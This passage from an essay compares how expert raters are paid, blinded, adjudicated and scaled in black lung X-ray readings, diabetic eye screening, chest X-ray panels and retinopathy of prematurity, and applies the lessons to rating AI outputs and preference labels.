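Money may have influenced the readers' judgment, or lawyers may have hired readers who already leaned their way. To separate these explanations, Friedman and colleagues compared the first reading of each miner's film, which the Labor Department pays for, with later readings that the department had not commissioned. Readers who had ever worked for employers found no disease in 77.2% of the first readings and 90.2% of the later ones. For readers who had ever worked for miners, the figures were 52.3% and 48.4%.

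This is suggestive, but the researchers pooled the readings instead of comparing each reader with themselves, so the most employer-friendly readers may have supplied more of the later readings. Lawyers could also withhold unwelcome results. If employers had suppressed about 63% of the positive readings, that alone would have raised the negative share from 77.2% to 90.2%. In 2017 the Labor Department began requiring the parties to disclose all the medical evidence they had obtained. On the other hand, employers have most reason to order another reading when the first one finds disease, which should have made the later readings more often positive.

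The fees give readers a reason to please a client, even without a bonus for a particular answer, because readers know which answers bring more work. A reading takes five to ten minutes. Robert Cohen, one of the researchers, told Louisville Public Media (2021) that a reading usually costs $75 to $100, but that coal companies may pay as much as $750 to $1,000.

Employers could also afford more readings. Where readers disagreed about whether a miner had the disease, employers' usual readers supplied two to four times as many readings as miners' usual readers. A simple majority vote would therefore have favoured employers.

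### Guidance on blinding and reader selection

Attfield and Petsonk of NIOSH responded to the asbestos dispute in December 2004. They pointed out that the examination measures a physician's ability at one point in time and does not monitor later work. By 2008 NIOSH had published recommended practices on its website, including advice for legal disputes.

The current version, NIOSH's *Contested Proceedings*, advises selecting readers at random from the largest available pool and blinding them to the person's medical history, the purpose of the reading and other readers' opinions. Blinding alone would not be enough, because a lawyer could still pick a reader known to be strict, even if that reader worked honestly and didn't know who the client was.

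NIOSH also advises fixing the number of readings in advance. If each honest reader has a 20% chance of calling a borderline film positive, a lawyer who orders five readings has a 67% chance of getting at least one positive. NIOSH recommends that two readers judge the film separately. If their grades fall on opposite sides of the legal threshold, a third reader grades it and the median grade is used.

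Larger programmes should mix in films with known answers, and readers should know about these checks. NIOSH's *B Reader Code of Ethics* forbids payment that depends on the finding or the outcome of a case, but it still allows high flat fees and repeat business. Friedman and colleagues therefore propose that the Labor Department handle all requests and payments, at one standard fee, with no contact between the reader and the party until the reading is submitted.

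NIOSH gives non-binding advice on legal disputes and refers complaints about individual readers to state medical boards. It has also agreed with the Labor Department to review some black lung readings, focusing on large opacities, as NIOSH's *Chest Radiography* explains.

### Pay and clients in AI rating

The evidence above concerns physicians, so applying it to AI raters is an inference. An entry examination can show that a chemist or a lawyer can spot errors in an AI answer, but not that they will keep looking for them when they are paid for speed or when their employer would prefer fewer flags.

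If raters earn a fixed amount per answer, and a careful check takes ten minutes but a quick one takes four, a careful rater earns 40% as much per hour as a quick one. Quotas would create the same pressure to rush if raters lost work for missing them.

Paying raters for agreement can be worse when violations are rare. If 5% of outputs break a rule, a rater who never flags anything is right 95% of the time. A rater who catches 80% of violations and correctly passes 90% of the other outputs is right only 89.5% of the time, and would earn a smaller bonus. A team that wants to reward accuracy should therefore score misses and false alarms separately, on hidden items with known answers.

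The client's interest matters most when a company pays raters to compare its model with a rival's, or when a product team needs a low violation rate before a launch. The company can hide from the raters which model wrote each answer and which team asked for the labels. Someone outside that team should assign the raters at random and decide in advance how many will judge each item. Otherwise the team could drop a strict rater or ask for new labels until the result looks better.

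A company could also test the effect directly by giving raters similar items under different pay schemes, or with different information about the client. It would need about 125 independent judgments under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, a gap as large as the one between first and later readings in the black lung records.

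## Consensus panels for diabetic eye disease images

Researchers at Google had specialists discuss each disputed photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, until they agreed on a grade. Under NIOSH's median rule, by contrast, no reader has to defend a grade to the others. The researchers used the agreed grades to develop and test an AI model.

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of vision loss. Several countries screen for it by photographing the eyes of people with diabetes. Graders commonly use a five-step scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, which means that fragile new vessels are growing. Patients with moderate or worse disease normally need a referral. The lower grades depend on very small marks. An eye counts as mild if its only abnormality is a microaneurysm,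 a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, but as moderate if the same red dot is a haemorrhage.

Graders disagree most about patients with more serious disease. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three Polish specialists with no training in grading examined photographs from 335 screening visits. They agreed on severity for only two of the 36 patients who had more than mild disease.

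### Voting, arbitration and discussion

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to settle disagreements between graders. Three or more graders can work independently and take a majority vote. Two graders can work independently and leave their disagreements to a third, usually more senior, grader, as in English breast screening. In adjudication, three or more graders first work independently and then discuss their disagreements until they all agree.

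A majority vote misses a lesion that only one of three graders saw. An arbitrator may notice it, but the result then depends on one person. Adjudication lets the grader who saw the lesion point it out to the others, but it takes the most time of the three methods.

Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 clear photographs and then meet to discuss every disagreement. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs but did not join the discussions. The table shows how well each group detected moderate or worse disease, using the specialists' verdict after discussion as the reference standard.

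| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist alone | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of the retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Each ophthalmologist alone | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

After discussion, the specialists graded 210 photographs as showing moderate or worse disease. By majority vote, they had earlier graded 185 of these as moderate or worse and 22 of the other 25 as showing no disease. Across the whole scale, discussion raised the grade of 97 photographs and lowered the grade of 16.

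The comparison favours discussion because it treats the grade reached by discussion as the truth, so discussion scores 100% by definition and any vote that differs from it counts as an error. If a forceful specialist had talked two colleagues out of a correct grade, the study would have recorded the correct grade as a mistake. The specialists also discussed only the photographs they disagreed on, so any lesion that all three missed counts as absent.

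The study shows that discussion changed many grades, mostly upwards, but it can't show how many changes were right. One partial check would be whether the ophthalmologists' grades were closer to the specialists' vote before discussion or to the specialists' verdict after it. A better check would use evidence from outside the photographs, such as another kind of scan.

### What the discussions exposed

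The reasons for the disagreements make it more plausible that discussion often helped. Some disagreements arose because dust or marks on a camera lens looked like microaneurysms. The same spot appears on many photographs from that camera, so a grader who hasn't recognised it as a lens mark will repeat the error.

A retina specialist also examined the 193 photographs on which the panel's verdict differed from the ophthalmologists' majority vote. The ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms in 69 of them. Another 39 involved artefacts, and in 33 of these the ophthalmologists had given a higher grade than the panel, presumably because they mistook the artefact for disease. In 30 cases, the two disagreed about whether a mark was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

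Other disagreements came from the grading scale. The specialists found that its official definitions did not settle, for example, whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. They agreed on more precise definitions within the official ones, and many of their disagreements then disappeared. All three said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors are in everyday practice, so a doctor who falls short of this standard may still be doing ordinary competent work.

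The discussions also revealed that some specialists had been using the wrong rule for macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. They had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, but the protocol specified one (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye). Krause and colleagues corrected the final grades and left the specialists' independent grades for this condition out of the analysis. The separate set of photographs used to tune the model kept the two-diameter rule, so even two adjudicated sets from the same project used different definitions of macular edema.

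A team can find such problems earlier by testing its instructions on a small batch. For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 people who worked on medical AI at Google. One manager recalled that half the labellers had read a question one way and half another, and said "at least half of our data set was useless." The teams had since learned to write instructions with clinicians, try them on a few trusted labellers, and test new labellers before giving them real work.

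A clinical specialist also told Freeman and colleagues that asking labellers how confident they were that a condition may be present could add unpredictable noise. The specialist advised that, if the aim was to miss as few cases as possible, it was better to ask whether the condition could be ruled out. An AI team could likewise ask raters either whether an answer is unsafe or whether they can rule out harm. The second wording would probably produce more flags, though none of these studies tested it on AI outputs.

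### Cheaper labels for training, adjudicated labels for tuning

It was impractical for Krause and colleagues to adjudicate every image, so they trained the model on 1,665,151 images with labels that took less work, from graders at the screening network EyePACS and from ophthalmologists or trainees working alone. They adjudicated only 3,737 other images, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and used these for tuning, which means choosing between versions of a model, for example by image resolution or network design, and setting the model's threshold.

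The training labels came from EyePACS graders, who gave one grade to a whole eye, and ophthalmologists, who graded single photographs. The researchers trained the model to predict each kind of grade separately instead of merging them. A team with preference labels from both contractors and experts could try training a reward model the same way.

Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with significantly improving the model. But they also raised the image resolution from 299 to 779 pixels a side, added training images, adopted a newer network design and trained the model on all five grades instead of a yes-or-no answer. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for moderate or worse disease.

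| Reference standard | Google's 2016 model | Same model, higher resolution | Full new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' verdict after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Higher resolution alone accounts for 0.018 of the 0.044 improvement measured against the adjudicated grades. The other changes together account for the rest, and no comparison isolates the effect of tuning on adjudicated images. The researchers also list the effect of adjudicating training images as future work.

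There is better evidence that adjudicated grades helped the researchers recognise when a change had improved the model. For detecting mild or worse disease, higher resolution raised the area under the curve from 0.952 to 0.984 against adjudicated grades, but only by about 0.01 against the majority vote. A microaneurysm may fill a single pixel at the old resolution and about seven at the new one. A model using the higher resolution can find more of them, but finding those that most graders missed doesn't improve its score against the majority vote. Scores against adjudicated grades also had narrower confidence intervals. For moderate or worse disease, however, higher resolution alone produced a larger gain against the majority vote (0.026) than against the adjudicated grades (0.018).

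The full model found 97.1% of moderate or worse cases with a specificity of 92.3%. It caught more disease than any of the specialists but raised more false alarms, partly because the researchers chose a low threshold. Commercial systems have since spread. Eyes On Eyecare's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026) reports that the sensitivity of eight of them for disease that needs referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%.

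### Remote panels and a rubric for features

Getting three specialists into one room is expensive. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019) tested whether specialists could work separately online instead. Five panels of three retina specialists adjudicated the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person, and the other four used a web tool in which the specialists took turns reviewing each disputed photograph until they agreed. Two of the online panels recorded only the severity of the disease, and the other two used a rubric that also covered individual features of the photograph.

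The two severity-only panels agreed with the in-person panel at weighted kappas of 0.948 and 0.943, and the two rubric panels did so at 0.921 and 0.963. The rubric made no consistent difference to the final grades, but the panels that used it needed fewer rounds to agree. This is probably because the rubric lets graders see which finding they disagree about, such as a haemorrhage, so they can look at the same spot without first having to work out why one recorded "mild" and the other "moderate".

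The kappas are high partly because this weighting counts a one-step disagreement a sixteenth as much as a four-step one. In Krause and colleagues' study, the kappa between the specialists' vote and their later verdict, weighted the same way, was 0.91, even though the vote had missed 12% of the cases that needed referral.

For AI raters, a feature-by-feature rubric might ask whether an answer contains a false statement, leaves out a necessary warning or ignores part of the question, before asking for an overall grade. The idea that this would shorten discussions is an inference, but there is some evidence that safety raters need separate questions. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people labelling conversations for non-violent crime were not unanimous on about 30% of them, compared with 8% for three AI models.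 One cause was that people filed a conversation under a single category, such as financial harm, when the task allowed several. A form that asks about each category in turn would make this mistake harder to make.

### When two panels discuss the same image

A panel can agree easily and still reach a different answer from another panel. In Duggan and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, the two panels settled 88% of their internal disagreements within two rounds of online discussion. The radiologists commented in random order, without knowing one another's identities, to keep a senior or forceful member from dominating.

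Fractures and edema were the only findings on which the two panels agreed clearly more after discussion than under majority voting. For enlarged hearts, alpha rose from 0.66 to 0.68, and for collapsed lungs it stayed at 0.51. For nodules it fell from 0.37 to 0.33, because one panel tended to record possible nodules as uncertain rather than absent. Members of each panel disagreed about whether one X-ray showed a collapsed lung, and after discussion one panel decided that it did and the other that it did not.

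For every finding except fractures, the second panel reported 25 to 66 additional positive X-rays after discussion. Each panel seems to have settled on its own threshold. A team that measures agreement only within a panel would miss such a difference.

Discussion worked well when a reader could offer evidence the others could check. On one X-ray, a lone dissenter compared the width of the heart with that of the chest and persuaded two colleagues that the heart was enlarged. For edema and enlarged hearts, where readers differ mainly in their thresholds, Duggan and colleagues recommend agreeing on clear thresholds as well as discussing disputed cases.

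If the same holds for AI outputs, one rater who finds a false statement in an answer should be able to convince the others by pointing to it. Discussion would help less with a dispute about whether an answer is too blunt, unless the team has first said how blunt an answer can be.

### Specialists' discussions as training material

Online adjudication leaves a written record of why specialists changed their minds. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) tested whether less specialised graders could learn from that record. Three retina specialists had labelled 499 images, agreeing at once on 329 and discussing the other 170. The researchers paired images that the specialists had disagreed about for the same reason, then put one image from each pair in a training set and the other in a test set, with 36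 images in each set.

Ten eye care professionals labelled the training set for four diseases. They then reviewed the images they had got wrong. One group saw only the correct answers, while the other also read the specialists' discussions.

Participants who read the discussions strongly agreed that they understood the reason for the correct answer, and could explain it to a colleague, in 49.1% of the cases they reviewed, compared with 17.5% in the other group. They also planned to change how they labelled after 55% of cases, compared with 41%. Participants rated their own understanding, and the researchers did not test whether they could explain the answers.

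Accuracy improved less, and the researchers found a difference between the groups on only one of the four diseases. For retinal artery occlusion, a blocked artery in the eye, accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points (from 83% to 93%) in the group that read discussions and by 1.7 points in the other group. For diabetic retinopathy, accuracy among readers of the discussions stayed at 61%. With four diseases each tested at the 5% level, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one would appear to improve by luck. Ten participants are also too few to establish an effect of this size.

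The graders who had read discussions became less confident on the test images and found them harder. This may be a good result, because they had learned that specialists argued over such images, while the other group had seen only an answer key, which makes every case look settled. Some discussions were also poor teaching material because they were vague or consisted of a single comment.

An AI team could save its experts' written arguments and show them to new raters in the same way. The experiment suggests that raters would understand the standard better, but it provides only weak evidence that they would apply it more accurately.

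### Truth or conformity

A panel might agree because the best argument persuaded everyone or because someone got tired of arguing. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* with 316 people paid to label text online. In one task, participants judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place, and the researchers knew the right answer for 25 of the sentences. In the other, they judged whether a product review was sarcastic. The researchers formed groups of three, each with one dissenter. After two rounds of written discussion under pseudonyms, each person gave a final answer privately and could also call the case irresolvable.

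People answered more accurately on the sentences after discussion. Two smaller groups reconsidered their answers without discussion, one after seeing how others had voted and one without seeing the votes, and neither group improved detectably. This suggests that the improvement came from hearing arguments rather than from knowing they were outnumbered, although these two groups had only 26 and 24 people.

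The researchers also tested for groupthink. When two members initially agreed and the third did not, the group ended with the majority's original answer about half the time. This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that their method discourages groupthink. The remaining cases include groups that never reached agreement. Also, if the majority is usually right, a group free of social pressure should side with it more than half the time.

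When one member dominated the discussion by writing much more than the others, the group was more likely to settle the case and to settle it correctly. Perhaps someone who knew the answer explained it at length and the others gave way. The finding is a correlation from short tasks among strangers of equal standing, so it is weak evidence about discussions between a junior doctor and a professor. Groups were less often right when members thought the case needed more expertise than they had, which makes sense because discussion can only spread knowledge that a member already has.

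Groups had more trouble agreeing when members thought a case was subjective, the definition was unclear or the evidence was contradictory. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) used discussion where raters disagreed and extra context where the item was ambiguous. Among the 10% of online comments whose toxicity was most uncertain, disagreement fell by 11.2% and ambiguity by 25.7%. In a simulation, giving every item the same treatment reduced one kind of uncertainty but increased the other.

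*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces disagreements over safety labels to raters misunderstanding the task, interpreting an unclear policy differently, or holding different values. Discussion can correct a misunderstanding and show where a policy is unclear. But if raters hold different values, a unanimous verdict may only mean that some of them gave way, and the team would do better to keep the split labels or decide what the policy should be.

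High agreement after discussion doesn't show that raters are reliable. In *DeliChess* (2026), 12 trainees who labelled remarks from discussions of chess puzzles matched the reference labels 65% of the time at first, and 92% after seeing those labels and revising their answers. The researchers warn that the second figure shows only how the trainees responded to seeing the answers. To find out whether raters now share a standard, a team has to give them new items to label separately.

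### Discussion among AI models

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, and some have them discuss their disagreements. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), discussion raised the models' accuracy and agreement on all five datasets. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that, after discussion, groups of three models were closer to human reviewers' verdicts on a set of papers than the average of their initial ratings had been. The typical gain for a group was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

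But models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o, now an old model, on 825 utterances that two experts had labelled by consensus. Two copies of the model, each prompted to imitate one of the experts, disagreed on 110 of the utterances. The copies settled 100 of these disagreements through discussion, but their answers matched the experts' consensus on only 22% of the 110. When the copies argued from the experts' original labels instead, they reached the experts' consensus only about half the time.

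Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the opening answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in 100 groups. The AI groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and whether an AI group agreed was unrelated to whether it was right.

Clearer instructions can have the same effect. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without reference to human labels led AI judges to agree more with one another but no more with people. Voting doesn't solve the problem when the judges err in the same direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that all four of its AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. GPT-5.5, for example, was too lenient in 16 cases and too strict in one.

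### Adjudicating evaluation sets first

Adjudication is slow, so a team that can't adjudicate every label should start with the evaluation set. An error in a small evaluation set distorts every comparison the team makes with it, while an error in one of a million training labels has little effect on the model unless many of the labels share it.

Krause and colleagues' counts show roughly how much scoring against a majority vote can distort a model's results. Suppose the specialists' verdicts after discussion were all correct, and a model reproduced them all. If it were scored against their earlier majority vote, its sensitivity would be only 95%, and 25 of its correct detections would count as false alarms, while a model that copied the majority vote, including its mistakes, would get a perfect score.

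Many developers do not go this far. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to test AI devices that read eye images. One grader set the reference standard for 29 of them, two graders for 43, and three or more for 41. The number of graders was not specified for the other 54.

An adjudicated set can also be used to calibrate cheaper judges. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), pairs of senior doctors reviewed hospital cases separately, met to agree on a diagnosis, and then scored a diagnosis made by an AI model or on the ward. The researchers used 330 of these evaluations to calibrate a jury of AI models. Google similarly used expensive judgments to set the standard for many cheap ones.

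If even an evaluation set is too large to adjudicate, the team can start with its most doubtful labels. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) did this for a test of medical calculations. The researchers ranked items by how far the original answer differed from a recomputed one, then sampled 50 from the ranked list for physicians to work out again without seeing either earlier answer. Correcting only disputed items leaves shared errors in place, as happened when the retina specialists discussed only their disagreements, so a team should also check a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed.

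Models being tested should not help decide the labels they are scored against. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people reviewed the labels of a test for detecting false statements in AI summaries, and could see explanations from the two models being scored. If the people still disagreed after discussion, the label was decided by five votes, one each from the two people, the original label and the two models. On a yes-or-no label, the two people's votes cancelled out, so the models decided the label whenever they agreed with each other.

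## Ranking or grading: retinopathy of prematurity

After discussion, each of the two panels in Duggan and colleagues' chest X-ray study had its own threshold. Specialists who examine premature babies' eyes also differ in their thresholds, but they largely agree on which of two eyes looks worse. Researchers have therefore tried asking them to rank eyes instead of diagnosing them, although doctors still have to decide where in the ranking treatment should begin.

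Retinopathy of prematurity is abnormal blood vessel growth in the retinas of babies born early. In severe cases, the vessels at the back of the eye become unusually wide and twisted, which is called plus disease. Vessels that look abnormal, but not enough for plus disease, are classed as pre-plus. According to *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, a diagnosis of plus disease contributes directly to the decision to treat the eye with a laser or injections. If doctors recognise severe disease too late, the retina may detach and the child may go blind.

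*Evaluation of a novel retinopathy of prematurity severity scale applied by clinicians*, by Campbell, Kim and colleagues, describes how the diagnosis of plus disease came to matter so much. An early trial tested treatment for babies who had both plus disease and a set amount of new vessel growth, which doctors measured in clock hours around the retina. A later trial supported treating plus disease whatever the extent of the growth, so treatment came to depend more on a judgment by eye. Doctors have a standard photograph of plus disease for comparison, but in one study some experts diagnosed it in up to six times as many babies as others did.

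### Same order, different cut points

In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) asked six experts, each with at least ten years' experience, to classify 34 images as normal, pre-plus or plus. Weighted kappa between pairs of experts averaged only 0.27 and ranged from 0.06 to 0.63. The experts also compared the images two at a time, and the researchers turned each expert's choices into a ranking by severity. The correlation between two experts' rankings averaged 0.84, and the lowest was 0.74.

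In a companion study, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement. Eight experts classified the images, with an average weighted kappa of 0.30. When the researchers ordered the images by average grade, each expert had consistent cut points, the levels of abnormality at which they switched from normal to pre-plus and from pre-plus to plus.

An invented example shows how much disagreement different cut points alone can cause. Two experts rank the same ten images identically, from 1 (mildest) to 10 (most severe).

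| Images | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normal | Normal |
| 3–4 | Pre-plus | Normal |
| 5 | Plus | Normal |
| 6–7 | Plus | Pre-plus |
| 8–10 | Plus | Plus |

The experts give different diagnoses for five of the ten images, and their unweighted kappa is 0.26. Expert A finds plus disease in six babies and Expert B in three. But if they compared the images in pairs, they would agree on all 45 pairs.

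The real experts were not this consistent. In Campbell and colleagues' data, the image and the expert's general strictness together accounted for 82% of the variation in grades in one set of images and 66% in the other. A cut point can't explain the rest. According to the later severity-scale study, experts who reach different diagnoses often point to different features of the image, and experts are more likely to see plus disease when they know the baby is at high risk.

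The gap between 0.27 and 0.84 also exaggerates the benefit of comparison, because weighted kappa falls when one expert is stricter than another and correlation does not. In the severity-scale study, five graders scored 499 images from 1 to 9 without comparing them in pairs, and their scores had an average weighted kappa of 0.67 but an average correlation of 0.88. A diagnosis is also a single judgment, while an expert's ranking can draw on several judgments of each image, which average out momentary lapses.

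### Turning pairwise choices into a scale

Researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model to turn a set of pairwise choices into scores. It gives each item a score s and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing item i over item j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

If two items have equal scores, each wins half the time. An item whose score is one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one two points higher wins 88%. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) describes how a computer fits the model by searching for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues used a related method called Elo, which chess organisations use to rate players. Elo updates the scores after every comparison, and the winner gains more points if its win was unexpected.

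The formula shows why comparison removes differences in strictness. If a lenient rater sees every item as c points better than a strict rater does, the difference the lenient rater sees between two items is still (s_i + c) − (s_j + c) = s_i − s_j. But comparison does not remove pattern noise. A rater who cares most about accuracy may still choose a different answer from one who cares most about tone. Since the HealthBench physicians differed little in strictness, comparison would probably remove much less of their disagreement than it did for plus disease.

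The same arithmetic creates a problem for safety. Adding ten points to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero and no point at which an item becomes acceptable. A reward model usually learns from preference labels through the same formula, and a neural network calculates each answer's score from its text. If raters only compare answers to the same question, their labels also don't establish whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another.

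### Severity scores and reference photographs

Eye specialists have since moved towards a continuous scale of severity. The researchers behind the severity-scale study trained an AI model to estimate the probability that an image is normal, pre-plus or plus, and then combined the probabilities:

severity score = 1 × P(normal) + 5 × P(pre-plus) + 9 × P(plus)

An image with probabilities of 0.2 for no plus disease, 0.5 for pre-plus and 0.3 for plus scores 5.4. Across 6,344 eye examinations, the median score was 1.2 for eyes without plus disease, 5.1 for pre-plus and 8.8 for plus. In *Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022), the score correlated at 0.90 with the average diagnosis of 34 international experts.

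But this score partly measures the model's confidence. If the model is certain that two eyes have plus disease, both score 9, even if one is much worse. The researchers acknowledge that the score has the same limits as the three categories used to train the model.

A scale like this lets a hospital track a baby's disease from one examination to the next, because it shows a rise from 4 to 6 even if both scores count as pre-plus. It also separates describing the vessels from deciding on treatment. "Plus disease" implies that the baby needs treatment, while a 7 means only that the vessels look worse than a 6. *Variability in Plus Disease* (Choi, Brown and colleagues) used the score to compare clinicians' thresholds for treatment.

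People can also grade on a continuous scale without an AI model. Binenbaum, Stahl and colleagues (2024), in *P Score*, chose nine photographs showing increasingly abnormal vessels. Thirty ophthalmologists graded 150 images twice, a week apart, once with the usual three categories and once by choosing the closest of the nine photographs. The intraclass correlation was 0.67 with the categories and 0.75 with the photographs.

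This is a fairer test than the comparison between 0.27 and 0.84, because the same people graded the same images and the researchers used the same statistic for both methods. The improvement is modest, and the photographs may not account for all of it, because a nine-step scale also preserves differences that three categories lose. Half of the ophthalmologists belonged to the committee that had developed the scale, so they may have found it easier to use. Binenbaum and colleagues do not yet want the P score to replace the diagnosis of plus disease in treatment decisions, so doctors still have to decide whether an eye has plus disease.

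### Comparing AI answers or scoring them

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both formats with 51 lawyers. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by instructions on how much depth, precision and nuance to show. Each lawyer scored answers against an expert-written rubric on some tasks and compared answers in pairs on others.

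| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Higher-quality answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation of pooled ranking with intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Guessing would pick the higher-quality answer half the time, so the rubric scores were barely better than chance. The gap in the pooled rankings looks larger because pooling magnifies small advantages. Each pair of quality levels had about 17 comparisons on each task. The majority of 17 independent judgments is right about 93% of the time if each judgment is right 67% of the time, but only 64% of the time if each is right 54% of the time.

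Part of the lawyers' success with comparisons may have come from choosing the longer answer, since the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues collected another 300 comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the advantage over chance. If that share applied to all the comparisons, the win rate without the effect of length would be about 56%, close to the rubric's 54%. But length may have helped the rubric scores too, and a thorough legal answer may need to be longer.

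The rubrics may also have suited the test poorly. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, which suggests that many criteria did not capture the depth and nuance the researchers had varied. The experiment is therefore better evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

Comparing two answers takes less time than scoring one, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly as answers are added. At the lawyers' median speeds, scoring ten answers would take about 47 minutes, while comparing all 45 pairs would take about 86. A team can save time by comparing only some of the pairs.

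*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which eight people judged how well captions matched images. When comparing two captioned images, pairs of participants made the same choice 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. Their direct ratings from 1 to 5 correlated at 0.65. But the comparisons were easy, since the better item was typically at least two points ahead on the five-point scale. Percent agreement and kappa are also different statistics from correlation, so these results can't show how much comparison improved agreement.

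### Preferred answers and safe answers

A rater who compares two dangerous answers still has to choose one, and the preference label does not record that both were dangerous. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested how well clinicians' preferences reflect safety. They analysed 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 AI models, made by more than 700 clinicians who did not know which model wrote each answer. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or below counted as a failure.

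The table shows five of the models in order of preference.

| Model | Bradley-Terry score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Llama 3.3 about 79% of the time, even though GPT-OSS's answers failed on harmlessness more than twice as often. Across the 12 models with published figures, how clinicians ranked the models was almost unrelated to how often the models failed on harmlessness (rank correlation 0.06).

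The models did not all answer the same questions, which weakens this comparison between them. Some, including GPT-4o, also had to interpret heart tracings, on which 87% of the accuracy ratings were failures. Harder questions can raise a model's failure rate without making clinicians prefer it less often, because each preference compares answers to the same question. Failure rates and preferences could therefore diverge across models even if clinicians always preferred the safer answer.

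Elhassan and colleagues provide better evidence from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and scored both. Clinicians chose the answer they scored as less accurate in 2.1% of comparisons and the one they scored as less harmless in 4.0%. The two answers tied on harmlessness in about 42%. When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer about 93% of the time. Clinicians' choices therefore seem to agree usually with their own safety ratings, although a clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything.

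The researchers also argue that surface features influence preference slightly more than safety does. A model using length, clarity and completeness explained preferences a little better than one using harmlessness and accuracy (a pseudo-R² of 0.59 against 0.55). But completeness also affects safety in medicine, where leaving out a warning can hurt a patient. The two sets of features also overlap heavily in what they explain, since a model using all of them reached only 0.73.

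The study therefore gives limited support to the idea that clinicians favour unsafe answers. It better supports the narrower point that a preferred answer can still be unsafe, since the most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18% of ratings. Elhassan and colleagues tried to correct the ranking by reversing a preference whenever the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This moved up several models that were more cautious, but the result is still only a ranking, and every model in it could be unsafe.

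### Choosing a format for AI raters

Comparison suits questions of relative quality, such as which of two model versions explains a topic better, especially when raters agree on what makes an answer good but differ in strictness. For a safety decision, raters need to grade each output against a fixed threshold. They could use example outputs from both sides of the threshold the way readers of dust-disease X-rays use standard images, although none of the studies above tested this on AI safety ratings.

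A team could also combine the two formats. Raters would compare a sample of outputs to rank them by severity, and the people responsible for the safety policy would decide where in that ranking outputs become unacceptable. Outputs just above and below the line would then serve as reference examples, much like the nine photographs in the P score. When raters compare two answers for quality, the form could let them mark both as unacceptable, so the team keeps that information.

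Blood vessels can be ranked in a single order because they become steadily wider and more twisted, but an answer that reveals someone's address and one that recommends a dangerous drug dose do not differ along one scale. The team would need a separate set of examples, and a separate line, for each kind of harm.

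## AI as one of the readers in breast screening

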